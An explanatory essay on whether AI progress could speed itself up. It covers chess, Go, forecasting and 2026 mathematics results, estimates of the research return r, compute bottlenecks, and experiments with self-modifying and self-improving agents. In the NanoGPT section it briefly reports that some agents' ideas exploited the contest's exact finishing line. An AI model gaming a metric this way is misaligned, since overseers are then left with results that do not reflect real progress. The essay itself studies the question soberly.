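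*Have We Seen an Acceleration in Discoveries?*, a research note for METR by Cunningham and Rush (2026), uses tests in which each new version of the chess program Stockfish plays 20,000 games against a frozen opponent. All the games run on one machine, so the results measure improvements in software alone. Stockfish gained about 675 points between 2013 and 2026, or roughly 50 a year, with no sign of acceleration. A lead of 675 points means odds of about 49 to 1. These points come from games between programs, so we can't simply add them to Deep Blue's level. But programs clearly kept improving after they beat the human champion, and they improved much faster than people did. The highest rating any person had reached rose from 2,851 in 1999 to 2,882 in 2014, about two points a year.

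Passing human level in 1997 made no obvious difference to how fast chess programs improved. There was little reason to expect one, because people wrote the programs both before and after, and a program that plays better chess is not much help in writing the next one. Chess shows that progress can continue past human level without recursive self-improvement.

### Go

Go was much harder for computers. In 2013 the program Crazy Stone needed a four-stone head start to beat a retired champion. Two and a half years later DeepMind's AlphaGo beat a professional on equal terms, and it soon became far stronger than any human player. DeepMind published the ratings below in 2017. On a similar scale, the best people were rated about 3,600.

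| Version | Result | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | Beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in October 2015 | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee | Beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, 4–1 in March 2016 | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master | Won 60 online games out of 60 against top professionals around New Year 2017 | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero | Beat AlphaGo Master 89–11 in 2017 | 5,185 |

AlphaGo gained about 600 Elo points in the five months before the Lee Sedol match and about 1,100 in the ten months after it, so it improved by roughly 115 points a month both before and after it passed human level. It went from the level of an ordinary professional to one no person could match in 15 months, whereas chess programs took nine years to go from grandmaster to champion.

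Earlier versions of AlphaGo had learned partly from records of human games. AlphaGo Zero started with random moves and learned only by playing itself. Its neural network suggested promising moves and estimated who was winning. A search procedure used those suggestions to look ahead and usually found a better move than the network's first choice. Training then adjusted the network to predict the search's choices and the winner of each game. The improved network made the next search better, which produced better games to learn from.

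AlphaGo Zero overtook AlphaGo Lee after 36 hours of training. After 72 hours and 4.9 million games, it beat AlphaGo Lee 100–0. In a longer run with a larger network, it took about three days to pass AlphaGo Lee, 21 days to match AlphaGo Master, and 40 days to reach an Elo rating of 5,185. Its rating climbed straight past those of the best humans and began to level off well above them, with gains falling from roughly 60 points a day between days 3 and 21 to about 17 a day after that.

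This feedback loop was limited. DeepMind's researchers had designed the network, the search and the training procedure, and those designs did not change while the system learned. An older term for improving performance within a fixed framework is "weak" self-improvement.

A change of method could bring very fast learning. In December 2017 DeepMind introduced AlphaZero, which applied almost the same method to chess. After four hours of training on thousands of specialised chips, it overtook the current version of Stockfish, a program that built on decades of human work on computer chess. But its lead was modest. In a later match of 1,000 games, AlphaZero won 155 and lost 6, which is worth about 52 rating points, or one year of Stockfish's usual progress.

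A highly rated program can also have weaknesses, because ratings are based on results against the usual opponents, who may never expose them. In 2023 Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, won 14 of 15 games against KataGo, a program built on AlphaGo Zero's methods, using a strategy that another program had found by searching for flaws.

### Forecasting

Forecasters predict real events, such as how many cars a company will deliver, so they can't learn by playing millions of games against themselves. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared a team of the ten best AI forecasting bots with ten professionals who forecast for the website Metaculus. Each team's score depends on the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. A gap of 20 points per question means the better team typically gave the outcome about 1.2 times the probability the other team did.

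The bots trailed by 11.3 points per question in the third quarter of 2024 and by 8.9 in the next quarter. The gap then grew to 17.7, and to 20 in the second quarter of 2025. It had shrunk to 1.25 by spring 2026 and to 0.26 by that summer, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Someone extrapolating from the first four results would have expected the bots to fall further behind.

The professionals still have some advantages. When Wilson ranked everyone individually, four professionals finished ahead of every bot, and professionals took six of the top ten places, down from nine the season before. The bots varied a lot in quality, and a team of all 274 trailed the professionals by 12 points.

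In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute announced that AI had probably caught up with superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of prediction (*AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*). Good Judgment, a forecasting company, objects in *Not So Fast* that many of the benchmark's questions can be answered from sports or climate databases, and that the systems may partly be copying prices from prediction markets. If so, their scores depend on the human forecasters whose judgement set those prices. Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who now works with an AI forecasting company, wrote in 2025 that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters, but changed his mind in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026). At the time, bots held five of the top ten places in an open Metaculus contest.

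It is too early to know whether machines will surpass the best humans at forecasting, as they did at chess and Go. The bots' gain between spring and summer 2026 was too small to distinguish from chance, so their progress may have slowed just as they caught up. A slowdown would be less surprising in forecasting than in Go, because some events are close to unpredictable and nobody knows how much better than the professionals a perfect forecaster could be.

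### Mathematics

Within about half a year, AI went from trailing the best mathematicians to solving problems that none of them had been able to solve. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) dates the start of this period to May 2026, when an OpenAI model resolved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, the first fairly famous problem settled by a language model. In June the best AI scored 6 out of 10 on First Proof, a set of previously unseen problems, which was still below the level of top mathematicians, according to *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* (Castelvecchi, 2026).

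Less than three months later, OpenAI published its proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the question of whether smooth three-dimensional flow can break down had been open for roughly 90 years. TechSpot reported in *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest problems* that about 10,000 agents worked on the proof for 88 hours. That is 880,000 agent-hours, as many hours as one person would work in about 440 years. The comparison with June probably exaggerates how fast the models themselves improved, because OpenAI used an unreleased model and far more computing power on one problem than a test normally allows.

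In October OpenAI released hundreds of results at once, including a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. This is a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns how regularly the prime numbers are spread. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the proof needed only unexpected connections between known concepts, although mathematicians had expected any such proof to need new ones.

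On 20 November the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis, made with the company's model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it a day later. Dozens of people had compiled the code, two independent tools had confirmed that it proved the right statement, and several programs had checked the proof itself.

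Hardly anyone expected this so soon. Williams notes that the mathematician Terence Tao had recently suggested 2050 for an AI-assisted proof, and that superforecasters had given a 10% chance that any further Millennium Prize problem would fall by the end of 2026. (The Riemann hypothesis is one of these seven famous problems, as is Navier–Stokes.)

People contributed more to some of these results than to others. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites reporting that most of OpenAI's October results came from a single prompt, while Alpöge guided Claude through months of repeated work. The Riemann proof is therefore stronger evidence of what an expert and an AI can do together than of what an AI can do alone. Written versions of the proof ran to more than 250,000 pages, and it may take years to explain.

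The search for unusual elliptic curves is a less dramatic example. Elliptic curves are equations of the form y² = x³ + ax + b, and a curve's rank is roughly the number of independent starting points needed to generate all its solutions in fractions. Mathematicians took 18 years to raise the record rank from 28 to 29. In August 2026, Alpöge and the systems engineer Ava Howell used Claude to find curves of rank at least 30 and then 31 within a few days. Bischoff notes in *AI steals mathematicians' record for most complicated curve* that the prompt was fairly simple, but both knew the field well.

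After that, progress slowed. By mid-November, people using AI had searched about ten billion billion curves and found three of rank at least 32. All the record curves came from a technique the mathematician Noam Elkies introduced in 2006. A November entry in Quanta Magazine's weekly column *Transformation* treats this as a sign of AI's current limits, since neither people nor machines seem to have the new idea needed to settle whether there is a highest possible rank.

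That is a fair description of the search, which looks like a burst of rapid progress from an old method. But three months without a new idea is weak evidence about what AI can't do. The column appeared on 19 November, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis came the next day.

### Did discoveries come faster overall?

Famous results are a poor measure of the pace of progress, because we hear about successes and not failures. Cunningham and Rush instead looked for changes in the rate of public discoveries up to August 2026. They found the sharpest acceleration in software vulnerabilities, which are flaws that an attacker could use. The last column of the table below scales the partial 2026 counts up to a full year.

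| Software | Vulnerabilities disclosed in 2025 | Disclosed in 2026, up to the date shown | Yearly rate compared with 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| cURL | 9 | 36 (24 June) | 8 times |
| OpenSSL | 6 | 39 (5 August) | 11 times |
| Firefox | 210 | 342 (4 August) | 2.8 times |
| Microsoft products | 1,243 | 1,927 (11 August) | 2.5 times |

AI is openly credited with much of the rise in reported vulnerabilities at OpenSSL and cURL, but with only 1.3% of Microsoft's 2026 disclosures. The number of reported vulnerabilities overstates the gain in important discoveries. One database recorded 45% more vulnerabilities in the first half of 2026 than in the previous six months, but only 10% more that attackers were known to have exploited, though exploitation often comes later.

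In mathematics, monthly submissions of new combinatorics papers roughly doubled between January and July, from 377 to 743. More papers don't necessarily mean more discoveries. *Where is the acceleration of science?* (Brand, 2026) found that papers across several fields didn't contain more theorems, figures or tables than before, and that mathematical errors had not become rarer since 2022. Cunningham and Rush therefore also counted solutions to well-known lists of open problems. AI had helped solve three of them in 2026, which they called weak evidence of acceleration. The evidence is stronger now, because two Millennium Prize problems were solved with AI within eleven weeks that autumn, after people had solved only one in the 26 years since the list appeared.

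The third area, making algorithms more efficient, showed no clear acceleration. The seven examples included Stockfish, file compression, and contests to train small neural networks as quickly as possible. AI had set a record in one of the training contests, cutting the time by about 23%, but such gains were not unusually large by past standards. This area is the most relevant of the three to recursive self-improvement, because efficiency is what AI researchers would try to raise. Companies also have the most reason to keep discoveries in this area secret, so the lack of a clear acceleration in public results can't rule out one inside those companies.

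### What carries over to AI research

Machines passed the best humans in chess, Go and mathematics, so an AI that becomes as good as the best AI researchers will probably surpass them too. It is harder to infer whether that will take months or years. Passing the best humans took nine years in chess, 15 months in Go and about half a year in mathematics, but these periods start from different levels of ability, so they don't show a trend.

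Success is faster and easier to measure in games than in much of AI research. A program can determine who won from the rules almost instantly, and AlphaGo Zero could play about 19 training games a second during its first three days. An AI researcher who wants to know whether an idea improves the largest models may have to wait months for a training run. Mathematics falls somewhere in between, since the proof checker Lean can verify a proof automatically but not whether the theorem was worth proving. Some research tasks, such as making code run faster, are more like games, so AI should pass people earlier on these than on choosing a research direction.

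Of the evidence from these fields, the growth curves apply least to AI research. AlphaGo Zero got better at Go but never at designing learning systems. An AI that succeeded at AI research would change the learning method itself, as people did when they replaced hand-written chess programs with AlphaZero. AlphaGo Zero's curve climbed steeply and then flattened, but we can't infer that progress in AI research would do either. AI speeding up work on other programs would be more relevant evidence. Stockfish offers a small example, since by August 2026 its developers had credited a language model with only one change, which made the program 0.6% faster.

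## Estimates of the feedback from past research data

In the growth models, progress speeds up after AI takes over the research only if the return to research, r, is above 1. Researchers have tried to estimate r from data on the years when people did the research. If efficiency and effort both grew steadily, r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort.

### Harder ideas can still pay

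*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) compared research effort with results across a range of industries, products and companies. In every case, research effort rose while research productivity fell. The main example is Moore's law, the doubling of the density of computer chips about every two years. Keeping up that pace now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Research productivity in the chip industry fell by about 6.8% a year, according to The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017), which covered an early version of the study.

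Past progress in computer chips implies a high r. A doubling every two years is a continuous growth rate of about 35% a year, and the industry sustained it with research effort that grew by only about 7% a year, which makes r roughly 5. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) gives similar figures, about 7 for computer hardware historically and about 5 for graphics chips from 2006 to 2022, though Eth and Davidson suspect that both are somewhat too high. This high r didn't lead to an explosion in chip progress because better chips, unlike better AI, add little to the supply of researchers.

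### Estimates of r for AI software

AI software is harder to measure. Epoch estimates that the compute needed to train an image recognition model to a fixed standard halved about every nine months between 2012 and 2022. In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Anson Ho and colleagues estimated an efficiency gain of about 20,000-fold in nine years, or threefold a year. Studies usually approximate research effort by counting researchers or published papers in the field.

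Ho and Whitfill based their estimates in the Epoch essay *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025) on paper counts. The table compares them with earlier Epoch estimates and a newer one from Tadepalli. Each range covers 90% or 95% of the probability.

| What became more efficient | r | Range | Where the figure appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training image recognition models | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 | Forethought |
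| The same, estimated again | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | Tadepalli, from Ho and Whitfill |
| Training language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | Tadepalli, from Ho and Whitfill |
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | Tadepalli, from Epoch |
| Reinforcement learning (data needed) | 1.6 | not given | Forethought |
| Running language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | Tadepalli |

Most of the central estimates are above 1, but only the range for training language models excludes values below 1, and that estimate measures research effort by counting papers. Ho and Whitfill also tried measuring effort by OpenAI's staff and compute since late 2022. Staff grew about 2.3-fold a year and compute about 3.7-fold. They gave compute two-thirds of the weight because it accounts for about two-thirds of the spending, so research effort grew about 3.2-fold a year. With efficiency growing threefold a year, r is about 0.96, half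 the estimate from papers.

Neither measure captures all the relevant research effort. Language models rely on ideas from other fields, such as the "residual connections" in their standard design, which came from work on computer vision, and OpenAI also learns from academic research. Ho and Whitfill point out that academic staff and compute have probably grown more slowly than those of AI companies, so including them would raise r. Ho and Whitfill also had to assume that progress was steady, because their efficiency data consist of a single average growth rate.

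Tadepalli looks at the cost of running a model, because that determines how many AI researchers a company can afford. The available figures for efficiency growth range from about 9% a year to 3.2-fold a year. Dividing each by the growth in staff would put r between 0.1 and 1.4, and Tadepalli's weighted average is 1.07.

In Tadepalli's model, AI must also take over new research tasks fast enough. METR's time horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and Tadepalli attributes a little under half of that growth to software. From the lengths of METR's test tasks, Tadepalli infers that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that people still do. This gives a return of 3.45, well above the threshold of 1, though the range of 0.60 to 8.22 extends below it. Both conditions held in 49% of simulations, but Tadepalli warns against reading that as the probability of an explosion.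 Efficiency growth alone accounts for 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than all the other inputs together.

### Years of progress in one year

Davidson and Houlden turned such estimates into a forecast. They imagine that a company replaces each human researcher with 30 equally capable AIs that think 30 times as fast, while its supply of chips stays fixed. To choose a value for r, they started from the estimate for computer vision and adjusted it step by step:

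1. They began with 1.4.
2. They doubled it to 2.8, because a company can use more efficient training to make its AIs smarter as well as more numerous.
3. They raised it to 4 for improvements made after pretraining, such as fine-tuning and better harnesses.
4. They cut it to 3 because compute for experiments would stop growing.
5. They cut it to 1.7 because researchers would no longer find the easy discoveries that each new scale of hardware opens up. This step relies on an OpenAI estimate that efficiency in vision, measured at a fixed level of performance, doubled every 16 months instead of every nine.
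6. They cut it to 1.2 because returns should worsen as software approaches its limits.

They then allowed r to be up to three times higher or lower, from 0.4 to 3.6, which gives about a 60% chance that r is above 1. The adjustments matter more than the original data. Without the doubling in step 2, for example, r would be about 0.6, and progress would slow down from the start.

The other main input is how much faster software would improve as soon as AI took over the research. In an earlier study, five researchers gave survey answers that imply a speed-up of about 10 times when asked for a total, and 28 times when asked about each source separately. Davidson and Houlden also calculated the speed-up from their growth model. Thirty times as many researchers would make progress only 2.8 times as fast, because they duplicate one another's work and share the same chips. Thinking 30 times as fast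 would multiply the pace by another 5.5, for a total of 15. Davidson and Houlden chose a cautious median of 8, with a range of 2 to 32, partly because weaker AI would already have made some of the easiest improvements.

The simulation also needs a limit on how efficient AI training can become. The estimate of this limit starts from a guess that the first AI able to automate AI research will take about 10,000 times as much computation to train as a person uses while growing up. Better data and learning methods might then improve on human learning by a further factor of 10,000 to 10 billion. With an allowance for uncertainty about the first figure, the limit is 6 to 16 factors of ten above the efficiency of that first AI, or 6 to 16 years of progress at the recent rate.

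| Progress at the recent rate | Chance that it fits into one year | Chance that it fits into four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | 57% | 41% |
| At least 10 years | 18% | 12% |

Davidson and Houlden count software as half of recent progress, so three years of overall progress means six years of software progress. A constant eightfold speed-up would produce that in nine months. The forecast of three years of progress in one year could therefore come true even if r is not above 1, as long as r is high enough to keep progress from slowing too soon. For ten years of progress in one year, software would have to improve 20 times as fast as before, on average over the year, which usually takes both a large initial jump and further acceleration.

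The exact numbers deserve little confidence, and the paper presents them that way. The most useful result is that a wide range of plausible inputs leads to progress several times faster than today's, while 30 years of progress in one year would require a much higher ceiling on progress or a new approach to AI.

### Can thinking replace experiments?

Critics of such forecasts argue that a shortage of compute for experiments would hold back even a million AI researchers. This shortage could be decisive even under Davidson and Houlden's formula, which lets extra labour partly make up for scarce compute. If compute has a weight of two-thirds in research effort and labour has one-third, a company that adds only labour gets a third of the usual return. Ho and Whitfill find that this brings all their estimates of r below 1, with the estimate for language models falling from 1.89 to 0.63.

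The two-thirds weight on compute may be too high, though. *AI 2027*, a scenario forecast, asked AI researchers how much slower their progress would be with a tenth of the compute, and they said about 40%. The two-thirds weight implies a loss of between 60% and 80%, depending on how much researchers duplicate one another's work. Forethought adds that researchers can often learn from small experiments. OpenAI, for example, predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute. AI systems doing research could also catch bugs before a run starts and stop it as soon as the result is clear. But increasing labour 900-fold would change the ratio of labour to compute far more than cutting compute to a tenth, and researchers would probably use up these savings long before labour grew that much.

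In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu make two opposite estimates of how easily labour can replace compute. Both rely on compute having become much cheaper relative to wages. A company that can easily substitute chips for people should respond by buying far more compute per employee, while one that needs them in fixed proportions should barely respond. Whitfill and Wu gathered 27 company-years of data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. For each 1% rise in wages relative to the price of compute, compute per employee rose about 2.6%. Any figure above 1% means that labour can make up for a shortage of compute.

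The second model assumes that researchers need experiments close in size to the company's largest models. Those models grew so fast that each experiment became more expensive even as compute became cheaper. The estimate fell to −0.1, which is impossible in the model but statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the true value is zero, software alone could cause an explosion only if ideas became easier to find as algorithms improved, and in that case human researchers could cause one without AI.

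The data don't show which of these answers is right. Whitfill and Wu had no direct record of research compute, so they assumed that it was always a third of training compute. They wanted to measure the effect of the number of large experiments a company can run, but this assumption fixes that number, and they acknowledge that the second estimate could be badly wrong. The first estimate is also shaky, because it fell from 2.6 to 0.89, below the threshold, when they changed how they calculated the price of compute.

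### Gains that depend on scale

Compute could also matter if better algorithms work mainly in large training runs. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to identify which inventions had produced the 22,000-fold gain in training efficiency that Epoch estimated for 2012 to 2023. They trained small language models with and without individual improvements. Together, the improvements they tested made training only 7.9 times as efficient. Even with generous allowances for improvements they couldn't test, the total gain was less than 100-fold.

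The researchers found most of the missing gain when they compared designs at different sizes. The transformer, which underlies today's language models, replaced an older design called the LSTM. Its advantage grew with size, from about 8-fold to 29-fold within the range of their experiments, and they extrapolate to 352-fold at the scale of 2023's training runs. A better rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more data contributed another 3.7-fold. These two changes make up 88%, on a logarithmic scale, of the total 3,360-fold gain that the researchers account for.

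The extrapolation is long, since the largest transformer tested had only 29 million weights, and a small error in the trend would change the figure of 352 a great deal. The experiments also didn't test improvements in data. But if the pattern is right, much of the gain came from running a few inventions on ever more compute, which a company with a fixed supply of chips couldn't repeat. That would undermine the usual estimates of r, which credit the whole gain to research effort.

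The measured rate of progress also depends on what researchers compare new models with. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger models that all use the same modern design. The models' efficiency relative to LSTMs grows by 63% a year, but relative to ordinary transformers it stays at a factor of two, so the growth rate and r are both zero. The historical record contains little evidence of how quickly researchers would find methods suited to a fixed supply of chips.

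### The 15% threshold

Cunningham and colleagues avoid some of these problems by asking how much each gain in capability must help research. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and their condition for self-sustaining acceleration is

r × (rise in research effort per ECI point) × (ECI points per unit of efficiency) > 1

A unit of efficiency here is a 2.7-fold improvement, which has historically been worth about 6.5 ECI points, so a doubling is worth about 4.5. The estimate sets r at 1 because efficiency, staff and compute have all grown roughly threefold a year. Research effort therefore has to rise by at least 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15%, for each extra point. (Compounded point by point, this is nearly 17%, enough to double research effort over 4.5 points.) Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching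 from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 raised its research productivity by 15%.

The estimate of the actual figure starts in February 2025, when Anthropic released the coding agent Claude Code and the model Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Studies at the time had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Anthropic staff have since reported that AI makes them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point, because 1.09 to the 16th power is about 4.

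On these figures, the loop is not yet strong enough to sustain itself, and the 9% is probably too high. Staff tend to overestimate how much AI helps them, and their own work is only one part of research. They were also describing a different model, Claude Mythos Preview. But 9% is an average over a period in which AI became much more useful. If productivity doubled over the first 12 points and again over the last four, the gain per point would have been 6% at first and 19% at the end, above the 15% threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the figure is rising, so an average below 15% doesn't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration soon.

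The threshold is also uncertain because it depends on r. The table shows the threshold for other estimates of efficiency growth that Cunningham and colleagues list, assuming research effort still grows threefold a year.

| Growth in efficiency per year | r | Research gain needed per ECI point |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times (pretraining, small models) | 0.37 | 42% |
| 2.5 times (pretraining, largest models) | 0.83 | 18% |
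| 3 times (their choice) | 1 | 15% |
| 3.5 times (whole process) | 1.14 | 13% |
| 10 times (whole process, highest estimate) | 2.1 | 7% |

With the highest estimate, a gain of 9% per point would be enough. The growth of research effort is almost as uncertain, since companies don't publish how they divide their spending among staff, experiments and AI agents, and the use of agents has recently grown very fast. The figure of 6.5 points also rests on the assumption that better algorithms raise capability just as more compute does, which Gundlach and colleagues' results call into question.

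Research spending is another way to check the 9%. If one ECI point is equivalent to at most about 35% more copies of an AI researcher, research effort can rise by 15% per point only if running those AIs uses about half of the research budget. Nobody outside the companies knows the share, but most research compute in 2024 went to experiments.

### Why past data may not be enough

The main problem with the past data is that staff, compute and efficiency all grew together. More data of the same kind wouldn't show what a huge increase in research labour would achieve on a fixed supply of chips. Ho and Whitfill argue that researchers have learned most of what they can from existing data and should now run experiments. A company could give its teams randomly chosen compute budgets and see how much each one discovers. Researchers could also test whether methods that work in small training runs still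 help in large ones, and measure how much past progress came from better data. Cunningham and colleagues suggest also varying the amount of research labour, using AI agents as a cheaper substitute for extra staff.

Experiments would help most with the compute bottleneck, where we could learn more from a few months of randomised trials than from ten years of company accounts. They would help less with estimating r, which also depends on how quickly ideas become harder to find over many doublings. Ho and Whitfill also expect experiments to leave some questions open. Testing whether a method works at the largest scale takes as much compute as training a leading model, so only a few companies could do it.

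## Experiments with systems that improve AI

Researchers have begun to test parts of the self-improvement loop. They have built agents that improve themselves or other models, given agents problems that human researchers have also worked on, and timed programmers working with and without AI.

### An agent that rewrites its own code

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber once proposed a "Gödel machine", an AI that would rewrite its own code whenever it could prove that the change was an improvement. For real AI systems, such proofs are practically impossible. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced them with tests. Their system started with a simple coding agent that could run commands and edit files. The language model inside the agent, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, stayed the same throughout, but the agent could edit all the code around it. Each round went like this:

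1. The system picked a parent from an archive of earlier agents. It favoured agents that scored well and had few descendants, but every agent had some chance.
2. The parent went through the logs of its own attempts at coding tasks and proposed one new feature.
3. The parent added the feature to its own code, which produced a new agent.
4. The new agent attempted 10 tasks from SWE-bench, a benchmark that asks for fixes to real software. If it could still edit code, it attempted 50 more, and the best agents went on to another 140.
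5. If the new agent worked, it joined the archive, even if it scored lower than its parent.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the SWE-bench tasks, up from 20%. The researchers also ran the system on Polyglot, a benchmark that covers several programming languages. They tested the evolved agents with other models, and tested agents evolved on one benchmark on the other.

| Tested on | Model inside the agent | Evolved on | Original agent | Evolved agent |
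|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | SWE-bench | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| SWE-bench | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | SWE-bench | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| SWE-bench | o3-mini | SWE-bench | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| SWE-bench | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Polyglot | 20.0% | 24.5% |
| Polyglot | o3-mini | Polyglot | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| Polyglot | o3-mini | SWE-bench | 14.2% | 28.9% |

Most of the gains came from better tools and procedures. The original agent could only view or replace whole files, while later ones could view chosen lines and replace a single phrase. Later agents also made several attempts at a task and used a language model to pick the best. These changes still helped with a newer model. The original agent did no better with Claude 3.7 Sonnet than with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the evolved agent did clearly better with Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

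To test whether better agents were also better at making improvements, the researchers ran a version in which the original agent made every change. Its gains soon tapered off, while the full system kept improving, so some of the earlier gains did help produce later ones. But much of the improvement was catching up with existing agents, because the researchers had deliberately started with a very simple one. On SWE-bench, the best evolved agent did about as well as the best open-source agent designed by people, and worse than the best proprietary ones.

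A run took about two weeks, or roughly four hours per new agent, and the researchers don't know whether a longer one would have brought further gains. Ord's view that such gains run out quickly while the model stays the same therefore has not been tested on longer runs. The system also could not change how it chose parents. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes two later systems that work differently. The Huxley-Gödel Machine guides its search by rating whole family lines of agents, because an agent that scores well may still have poor descendants. Live-SWE-Agent builds new tools for itself while working on a task.

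### Loops that improve other programs

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, uses a similar loop to improve programs other than itself. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes how it works. A person supplies instructions, a starting program and code that scores each new version. Language models propose changes to the program, and the highest-scoring versions become the starting points for further changes.

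According to *Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025), AlphaEvolve has improved data centre scheduling, circuit designs and the code that multiplies matrices on chips. Training a neural network is largely matrix multiplication, so the faster code sped up part of the training of the models behind AlphaEvolve. This is a weak form of recursive self-improvement, because faster training leaves a company with more compute for its next model but doesn't directly make that model better at proposing code.

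AlphaEvolve also needs more human help than the description suggests. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of experts who used it for mathematics, found that they spent many months working out which goals and constraints would lead it to valid solutions. The evaluator scores solutions only on what it measures, so people have to notice when a high-scoring solution isn't what they intended.

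Andrej Karpathy's "autoresearch" applies the same idea to training a language model. Kahn (2026) reports in *'The Karpathy Loop'* that an agent worked for two days on 630 lines of training code for a small model. It changed the code, trained the model for a fixed time, checked a single score and used the result to choose the next change. In 700 experiments, about one every four minutes, it found 20 changes that helped. Together, these changes made a somewhat larger model train 11% faster, so the gains did not depend on the exact size of the test model. Karpathy expects every leading AI company to do the same at a much larger scale, with many agents testing ideas on small models and then trying the best ones on larger models.

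The model that autoresearch improves is far too weak to do research, so the agent gains nothing from its own discoveries. AIDE2, a 2026 system from the company Weco, comes closer to improving the system that does the research. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes it as an outer loop that changes the tools and instructions of an automated experiment loop and keeps the changes that score better on separate benchmarks. The paper also lists a system whose parallel agents found better ways to train a strong model using a weaker model's judgements, and outperformed people who had worked on the problem for a limited time.

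### The NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, allows a comparison of agents with people over a longer period. Contestants compete to train a small language model to a fixed level of accuracy as quickly as possible on eight H100 chips. The model has 124 million weights, like the smallest GPT-2. Between May 2024 and March 2026, 36 contributors set 77 records and cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speed-up.

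METR (2026) sorted the records by how deep each idea was and where it came from. Shallow and moderate ideas, such as adopting a new software library or adjusting a schedule, together made training about 21 times as fast, which is almost 90% of the total gain on a logarithmic scale. Ideas imported from elsewhere made training 6.7 times as fast, adapted ideas 3 times and newly invented ones 1.6 times (the factors multiply). Contributors began inventing ideas mainly after they had caught up with published research. Only one of the first 20 records was an invention, compared with a third of the later ones.

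An AI capable of only fairly shallow ideas could therefore have made much of this progress. But somebody had to invent the imported ideas, and deeper ideas can matter outside the contest. For example, the one early invention, a training method called Muon, was later used to train large models such as Kimi K2.

Four of the 77 records credit an AI agent alongside a person, and METR rated none of those four records as deep. One of the four agents noticed that the compiled program had been ignoring a setting, a bug people had missed for months. Four records are too few to show that agents have shallower ideas, especially since a random sample of recent human records would look much the same. The records don't show how many attempts failed or how much the human partners contributed.

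### What more spending buys

In July 2026 METR tested agents on the speedrun under controlled conditions. Six models each started from the 78th record and could spend up to $10,000, including the cost of chips, over five days. METR measured each model's "expenditure horizon", the budget at which the agent and a person would achieve the same improvement. The agent gives better value only below that budget.

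To estimate how much human work the improvements took, METR interviewed two of the contest's most successful contributors about six of their records. In total, these six records took about 140 hours and cut the time by 9.8%. Using the interviews and a language model's estimates for the other records, METR estimated that each 1% improvement took about 16 hours of work, or roughly $2,500.

Claude Opus 4.8 made training about 1.5% faster and had a horizon of $3,300. GPT-5.5 made it about 1% faster and had a horizon of $2,300. The older models GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 appeared to make progress, but their gains disappeared when METR repeated the measurements. The dollar figures are rough. If a 1% improvement costs people only $1,000, the horizon for Opus 4.8 falls to $120, and if it costs $10,000, the horizon rises to $14,400.

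The agents found most of their gains early and then slowed down. METR compares them to pickers who can reach only the lowest apples on a tree. Running such an agent a second time doesn't double the gain, because it finds mostly the same improvements. The speedrun's maintainer judged that about 70% of the two best models' ideas were worth adopting, but described them as "mostly fiddling with knobs". Some of the other ideas exploited the contest's exact finishing line and would be useless elsewhere. METR concluded that agents working alone had so far made little difference to progress on NanoGPT.

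While human contributors cut the training time from three minutes to one and a half, the labour needed for each further 1% reduction stayed about the same. In the standard growth model, this means β, the rate at which ideas become harder to find, was close to zero. METR doubts that this would hold over a wider range, and people's working hours are hard to estimate from their code. Still, the result is a useful counterexample to the assumption that returns must fall steadily.

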